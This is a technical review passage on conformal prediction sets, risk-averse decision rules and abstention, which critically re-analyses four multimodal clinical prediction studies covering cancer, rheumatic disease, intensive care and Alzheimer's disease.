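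If the set contains the true label, the patient's utility is at least the chosen action's lowest utility across the labels in the set. Coverage of 1 − α therefore guarantees at least that utility with probability at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below one half, no other rule has a better guarantee if the decision maker knows only the coverage.

Their main theorem shows that a decision maker who wants a high utility floor that holds with probability 1 − α loses nothing by working from prediction sets, provided they are the right sets. Suppose someone who knew all the probabilities had found the best possible policy for this goal. For each patient, the labels under which the policy's action meets its floor form a prediction set. These sets have coverage of at least 1 − α, and the worst-case rule applied to them does at least as well as the original policy.

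The right sets depend on the utilities. Suppose a patient is normal with probability 0.90, with the rest spread over the three diseases. Taking no action guarantees a utility of 10 with probability 0.90, and ordering tests guarantees 4 with certainty, so raising coverage from 90% to 100% lowers the guaranteed utility by 6. For a patient with probabilities of 0.6 for normal and 0.4 for COVID-19, the same reduction raises coverage by 40 percentage points. The group's algorithm, risk-averse calibration, gives coverage a weight relative to utility and increases that weight until the calibration examples reach the target coverage. The second patient therefore receives full coverage at a much lower weight than the first.

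On the X-rays, a policy that maximised expected utility from the classifier's probabilities took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-averse calibration at α = 2% reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. With these utilities, and if "normal" and COVID-19 are the only possible classes, the first policy takes no action only when "normal" has a probability above 0.57. The classifier must therefore have mistaken most of the COVID-19 patients for healthy ones, and a better classifier would leave fewer such errors for the risk-averse policy to correct.

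The worst-case rule ignores labels outside the prediction set, although the true label can fall there with probability up to α. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) accounts for these labels with a robust loss, which *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes as the largest expected loss possible when the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. If releasing a circuit with a Trojan has a loss of 200 and an inspection has a loss of 1, releasing a circuit with the set {clean} at the 5% level has a robust loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the robust rule sends it to the engineer. It would release the circuit only if the set were still {clean} at a level below 0.5%, which takes at least 200 calibration examples.

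Even this rule does not limit how often the worst mistake happens. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, measured severe-action errors, such as sending a melanoma patient to routine follow-up, as a share of all severe cases. When they added a penalty for such actions to Wang and Dobriban's method, these errors fell from 4.68% to 0.54% on COVID-19 X-rays, but the average modelled loss tripled from 0.39 to 1.18. Always choosing the safe action would have given an average loss of 2.94.

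Li and Yu certified error rates below 5% on the X-rays and on skin images, but not below 1% on any dataset. Certifying a rate below 1% on the X-rays would have required at least 1,233 severe cases with no errors, and they had 366. The requirement is so high partly because they tested many candidate policies. But even if they had tested only one policy and it had made no errors on their 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer, they could only have shown that its error rate was below 6.9%.

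Their policies were sensitive to the penalties assigned to each action. When they halved the penalty for harmful actions, no candidate policy met the 1% limit and severe errors rose to 3.05%. When they added referral to a specialist as an option with a low enough penalty, the policy referred everybody.

### The Bayesian objection

Getting the best average result requires the probability of each label, which a prediction set leaves out. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. Two circuits may both have the set {clean, infected}, although one is infected with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.60. At the prices above, inspecting a circuit costs less on average than releasing it if its probability of infection exceeds 1 in 200, so both go to the engineer. If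 a released Trojan cost only 50, the threshold would be 1 in 50 and the first circuit could be released, although the worst-case rule would still inspect both.

Kiyani and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities are the right information for maximising expected utility. Their claim is about people who want a lower bound on the utility they get. A Bayesian can reply that the utilities should already reflect a strong dislike of disasters. In the X-ray table, taking no action on COVID-19 scores 0. If it scored −50, maximising expected utility would mean taking no action only when "normal" was more than 91% likely, instead of 57%, so a probability-based policy would become cautious without prediction sets.

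This reply works only if the probabilities are right, and Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that estimating calibrated probabilities for many classes takes a lot of data. Wu and colleagues show that, on a diabetes dataset with a badly chosen prior, Bayesian intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes covered 49.2%, while conformal intervals covered about 79%. The conformal guarantee holds even when the model is poor, but it is weaker than what a Bayesian decision requires.

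*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) compares worst-case and expected-utility rules on two tasks with no single right answer, writing replies to students and writing reviews of scientific papers. It reports that the worst-case rule could make results worse by favouring generic text, which is acceptable under every label but not good under any of them. Rules based on expected utility tended to do better. One rule in the paper combines the two approaches by using the set to discard labels and then weighting the remaining ones by probability.

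People who receive a prediction set have to estimate the missing probabilities themselves. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people can use sets well. But Hullman and colleagues describe how people might mistake the 95% coverage for the chance that a particular set is right. An engineer who did so with the 1,000 circuits would be 95% sure of an "infected" verdict, when only 15 of 64 such verdicts (23%) are correct.

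The engineer needs that 23%, and the chip maker can estimate it from labelled circuits with a realistic share of Trojans by counting how often each label is true for each kind of prediction set. The estimate leaves out information the engineer has but the model lacks, such as a supplier's record. That information is often the reason for escalating a case to a person.

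## Multimodal clinical prediction: what prediction sets and abstention deliver

When a medical prediction system cannot decide a case, a doctor usually takes over, and the next piece of evidence is another scan or blood test. Four recent studies combined multimodal prediction with a measure of uncertainty, using records of patients with cancer, rheumatic disease, critical illness or Alzheimer's disease. Only the cancer and rheumatic disease studies built prediction sets, and both calibrated once, on the output of the fused model. None of the four merged p-values for a label across modalities, and none tested its results with doctors or patients.

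### Cancer: tissue images and gene activity

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* covers 3,747 breast cancer cases and 3,887 lung cancer cases from a commercial US database. Each case includes a scanned slide of tumour tissue and a measurement of the tumour's gene activity. For each cancer, the researchers set aside 1,000 cases for calibration and 300 for testing. Pretrained networks turned the slides into lists of numbers. For the gene data, principal component analysis, a standard compression method, mostly beat a large pretrained network.

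The researchers compared late fusion with equal weights for the two modalities to two joint networks. One uses concatenation, which attaches the gene data to every piece of the image, and the other uses co-attention, which lets the image and the gene data influence each other inside the network.

They built prediction sets for four tasks. The breast cancer tasks were to predict the tumour's subtype and its loss of heterozygosity, meaning how much of its DNA has lost one of the two parental copies. The lung cancer tasks were to predict the part of the lung where the tumour lies and the part the biopsy came from. The table gives the coverage, the average number of labels per set and the share of sets with a single label, all for concatenation.

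| Task | 5% error level | 10% error level | 20% error level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterozygosity (3 labels) | 95.4%, 2.35, 9.7% | 89.6%, 1.97, 24.9% | 79.0%, 1.53, 50.0% |
| Breast subtype (4 labels) | 94.8%, 2.36, 17.8% | 89.8%, 1.87, 35.0% | 79.5%, 1.38, 63.8% |
| Lung biopsy site (3 labels) | 96.4%, 2.71, 0.2% | 91.6%, 2.52, 0.7% | 82.6%, 2.17, 4.4% |
| Lung tumour site (3 labels) | 96.0%, 2.72, 0.5% | 91.5%, 2.51, 3.1% | 82.4%, 2.16, 10.5% |

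Coverage was close to the target for breast cancer and one to three percentage points above it for lung cancer. The paper attributes the excess to the difficulty of the lung tasks, but harder tasks enlarge the prediction sets without changing the target coverage. Chance is a simpler explanation, since measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 points with 300 test cases.

The lung prediction sets are nearly useless because they contain about 2.5 of the three labels at the 10% level. This is partly due to the labels themselves, which are "upper lobe", "lower lobe" and "lung, not otherwise specified". A sample from the upper lobe belongs to the third class if nobody recorded the lobe. Neither the image nor the genes can show whether the lobe was recorded, and the doctor who took the biopsy probably knows the lobe anyway.

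Fusion made the prediction sets clearly smaller only for breast subtype. At the 10% level, the fused models averaged 1.87 to 1.99 labels on that task, compared with 2.11 for genes alone and 2.34 for images alone. On the other three tasks, the fused models were within 0.07 labels of the better single modality. The gain on subtype may be partly an artefact of averaging each figure over several ways of compressing the inputs. With principal component analysis, genes alone identified the subtype correctly in 71% of cases, while concatenation averaged 65%.

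### What a rescue is worth

The researchers count a rescue when the top label is wrong but the prediction set still contains the true one. Across all their models and the four tasks, the rescue rate at the 10% level was 79.7%, which they call a meaningful safety net.

The rescue rate follows from two other numbers. Every non-empty set contains the top label, so a set covers the true label whenever the top label is right, and otherwise only through a rescue. Therefore

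rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

For heterozygosity, this gives (0.902 − 0.596) / 0.404 = 75.7%, which matches the published figure. The formula also reproduces the other three published figures. It gives the rate that a classifier guessing at random would have at the same coverage, and such a classifier would need sets containing about 90% of the labels.

| Task, all models, 10% level | Accuracy | Labels per set | Rescue rate | Labels per set if guessing | Rescue rate if guessing |
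|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterozygosity (3 labels) | 59.6% | 1.99 | 75.7% | 2.71 | 85.3% |
| Breast subtype (4 labels) | 64.1% | 2.00 | 72.6% | 3.61 | 86.9% |
| Lung biopsy site (3 labels) | 45.6% | 2.55 | 87.3% | 2.79 | 89.6% |
| Lung tumour site (3 labels) | 44.4% | 2.51 | 84.8% | 2.75 | 87.3% |

Random guessing would have had a higher rescue rate on every task, because at a fixed coverage the rate rises as the classifier gets worse. With 90% coverage, the rescue rate is 50% for a classifier with 80% accuracy and zero for one with 90% accuracy.

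A rescue is therefore useful only if the set also excludes at least one label. On the breast tasks, the sets exclude one of three labels or two of four, which can narrow the choice of next test. On the lung tasks, they exclude barely more labels than guessing would.

The paper describes one rescued patient in detail. The model gave "HER2-low" a probability of 0.368 and the true subtype, "HER2-negative", 0.364. HER2 is a protein on the surface of some breast tumours, and a "low" result can make a patient eligible for a particular drug. The prediction set contained both labels and "indeterminate", and excluded only "triple negative". A doctor who saw the set would rightly order another HER2 test, but the two nearly equal probabilities would prompt the same decision, so this case doesn't show that the set added anything.

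### Rheumatic disease: most patients flagged

Family doctors in Britain have to decide whether a patient with joint pain has an inflammatory condition, such as rheumatoid arthritis, or a non-inflammatory one, such as osteoarthritis. The two need different specialists, and a delay can mean missing the period when treatment is effective. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage multimodal fusion network with language models and uncertainty evaluation*, used the referrals of 5,007 patients from 128 practices. Language models processed the doctor's description of the complaint and the patient's medical history, and an attention network fused the two. For patients with blood results, a separate model processed those results, and a naive Bayes classifier combined its output with the text model's.

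The conformal step used one minus the fused model's probability as the score, at a 5% error level. The results for 231 test patients without blood results were:

- 54 sets (23%) contained only the correct label.
- 17 sets (7%) contained only the wrong label.
- 160 sets (69%) contained both labels, which told the doctor nothing about the diagnosis.

The model's top label was wrong for 70 of these patients, and 53 of those had a set with both labels. Wang and colleagues report this as flagging 75.7% of the errors. With two labels, this figure is the same as the rescue rate. The method also flagged 107 of the 161 correct predictions, or 66%, so it flagged wrong predictions only slightly more often than correct ones. It abstained on more than two thirds of the patients. Among the 71 who got a single label, 24% got the wrong one, compared with 30% of all patients when the model did not abstain.

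Wang and colleagues point out that the total error rate could fall to 7.4% if people corrected every flagged case, which would require doctors to be right about all 160 patients. If doctors were right about 70% of them, there would be 65 errors in total, compared with the model's 70. The paper cites a figure that only 40% of suspected early inflammatory cases referred by family doctors in 2019/2020 proved accurate. Nobody has tested how well doctors judge the flagged cases, or whether seeing both labels helps them. The data are retrospective, and Wang and colleagues plan prospective trials.

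The 7.4% error rate is also above the permitted 5%. This could be due to chance or to a change in the mix of patients. Only 25% of the test patients had an inflammatory condition, against 62% of the whole study population. The sets missed the true label for 3.5% of the inflammatory patients and 8.6% of the others. With the whole study's mix, these rates would average 5.4%. Label-conditional calibration would have kept the rate near 5% in each group, whatever the mix.

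Only 35 test patients had blood results as well. For them, 34% of the sets contained both labels, about half the share without blood tests, and the model's accuracy was 83%. This comparison overstates the benefit of blood tests if doctors order them for patients who are easier to classify. Eight of the 35 had an inflammatory condition, and two of them got a set with only "non-inflammatory". With so few patients, the true rate of this mistake could be from about 3% to 65%.

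Few patients have all three kinds of data, so merging p-values would suit this problem, as long as the text model's p-values are also valid among the patients who get blood tests.

### Intensive care: which patients count as uncertain

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied abstention without prediction sets. Their models used electronic health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient had. The system deferred the predictions with the highest entropy, which for a yes-or-no condition are those with a probability closest to 50%.

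The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. The selective version computes AUROC on the patients who remain after each amount of deferral, then takes the area under the resulting curve. If deferral removes the hard cases, the selective figure should be higher than the ordinary one. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives averages over the 25 conditions.

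| Model | AUROC, nobody deferred | Selective AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health record alone | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% |
| X-ray alone | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% |
| MedFuse (both, concatenated) | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| DrFuse (both) | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5% |
| MeTra (both) | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3% |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
| MedFuse, rare cases upweighted | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |
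| MedFuse, group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.3% |

In Lechuga López and colleagues' table, deferral lowered the AUROC of every model trained in the ordinary way, fused or not. All three fused models had a higher selective AUROC than either modality alone, and MedFuse lost less AUROC through deferral than the health-record model did. The table therefore does not support Lechuga López and colleagues' conclusion that fusion substantially degrades selective prediction.

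The losses are concentrated in the rarer conditions. For MedFuse, the selective AUROC was higher than the ordinary one for all nine conditions that affect more than 23% of patients, but for only one of the 16 rarer ones. In the worst case, acute cerebrovascular disease (which includes stroke and affects 8% of patients), the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560.

Deferral can lower AUROC even when a model is perfectly calibrated, so the miscalibration that the researchers blame is not the only possible cause. Suppose a model gives 100 of 1,000 patients a 60% probability of stroke, and 60 of them have had one. It gives the other 900 a probability of 2%, and 18 of them have had one. Its AUROC is 0.86. If it answers "yes" above 50%, it makes 58 errors, an error rate of 5.8%. Deferral sends the 100 uncertain patients to a doctor, and the error rate among the remaining 900 falls to 2%. But those 900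 all have the same score, so their AUROC is 0.5. When a condition is rare, the uncertain patients are the ones most likely to have it. A hospital would want to defer them, but doing so also removes the patients whose higher scores raised the AUROC.

The evidence for miscalibration has a similar weakness. Lechuga López and colleagues compute a separate calibration error using only the patients who have the condition, and it averages 49% for MedFuse. In the invented example, the model is right about 60 of the 78 stroke patients with 60% confidence, a gap of 40 points, and wrong about the other 18 with 98% confidence, a gap of 98 points. The average gap is 53 points, although the model is perfectly calibrated over all patients. For acute cerebrovascular disease, the published figure is 51%, while the ordinary calibration error is only 0.9%. Rare conditions tend to have both a high calibration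 error among patients with the condition and a low selective AUROC, so the correlation the researchers find between the two does not show that one causes the other.

The abstention rule is still not safe. In the example, 18 stroke patients get a "no" that nobody checks, because the rule treats a probability of 2% as just as certain as one of 98%. A hospital would need to know how the error rate changes with deferral and how many patients with each condition remain undetected, but the study reports neither. Label-conditional prediction sets would at least limit such misses.

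The remedies had different effects for reasons that the same example makes clear:

- Temperature scaling moves the probabilities towards or away from 50% but keeps their order of distance from it, so the system defers the same patients and the selective AUROC stays at 0.705.
- Upweighting counts patients with a rare condition more heavily during training, which raises the predicted probabilities. The patients near 50% are then of middling risk, and clear cases remain on both sides after deferral. The selective AUROC rose to 0.764.
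- Group-aware priors, a different change to training, had a smaller benefit and a larger calibration error.

Upweighting worsened the average Brier score from 0.135 to 0.197. For acute cerebrovascular disease, the score rose from 0.053 to 0.107, which is worse than the 0.074 from giving every patient a probability of 8%. The ordinary AUROC hardly changed, so the training mostly altered which patients counted as uncertain. A hospital might get the same benefit by keeping the original probabilities and deferring patients around a cutoff lower than 50%.

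### Alzheimer's disease: which scan is worth ordering

When a system abstains, someone has to decide which evidence to collect next. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, estimate how much each modality improves the prediction for a given patient, and put an interval around the estimate. The method has four steps:

1. Split the labelled patients into two halves. On the first half, train a separate model for every combination of modalities, including none.
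2. For each patient in the second half, compute how much each combination reduces the prediction error compared with using no modality.
3. Compute each modality's Shapley value for that patient. This is the modality's average contribution over all the orders in which the modalities could be added.
4. Fit curves that predict a low and a high quantile of the Shapley value from the patient's characteristics. The new patient's interval runs from one to the other.

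Suppose a patient's squared error is 4 with no scan, 3 with an amyloid scan, 2 with an MRI scan and 1.8 with both. The amyloid scan reduces the error by 1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The MRI scan reduces the error by 2 if it comes first and by 1.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.6. The two values add up to the total reduction of 2.2.

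If the user wants at most q modalities, the interval runs from the α/(2q) quantile to the 1 − α/(2q) quantile. For α = 10% and two modalities, these are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. The method then picks up to q modalities with the highest positive upper ends. It therefore ranks a scan whose contribution may lie between −1 and 3 above one with a range of 1 to 2. A doctor who has to justify an expensive scan might prefer to rank by the lower end.

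Chandy and colleagues tested this on 557 people from a long-running Alzheimer's study. They predicted a score for memory and cognition from three brain measurements: amyloid, a protein that builds up early in the disease; tau, a protein that typically appears later; and the thickness of the cortex on an MRI scan. Prediction improved quickly up to two measurements, then levelled off or got slightly worse.

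The intervals depended on sex, age, education, diagnosis and the APOE gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's. A doctor can know all of these before ordering a scan, so the intervals could in principle help in choosing one. However, the calibration half had only 175 people, and a 2.5% tail contains about four of them. Smoothing the curves also weakens the coverage guarantee somewhat. The proof that the selected modalities are nearly the best ones assumes a linear relationship between the inputs and the score, but the Alzheimer's models were boosted trees.

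The paper also reports p-values for each measurement in 12 subgroups. These test whether a measurement's average contribution is zero, so they are not conformal p-values for a label. Tau has a p-value of 0.014 for women and 1.00 for men, but the test is too weak to justify skipping the tau scan for men. For men, it sets everyone's sex to "male", reads 175 values off a single fitted curve and treats them as independent observations. Evaluating the curve at more points makes the p-value more extreme without adding evidence that the curve is right. With 36 such tests and no correction, some small p-values would also arise by chance.

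Even a precise Shapley value can lead a doctor to choose the wrong scan, because it averages over all orders in which the modalities could be added, while the doctor starts from the results already in hand. In the two-scan example, the amyloid scan has a value of 0.6 but would reduce the error by only 0.2 for a patient who has already had an MRI. The models trained in the first step could be used to compute this more relevant number and its interval in the same way. Chandy and colleagues leave data that arrive one modality at a time to future work.
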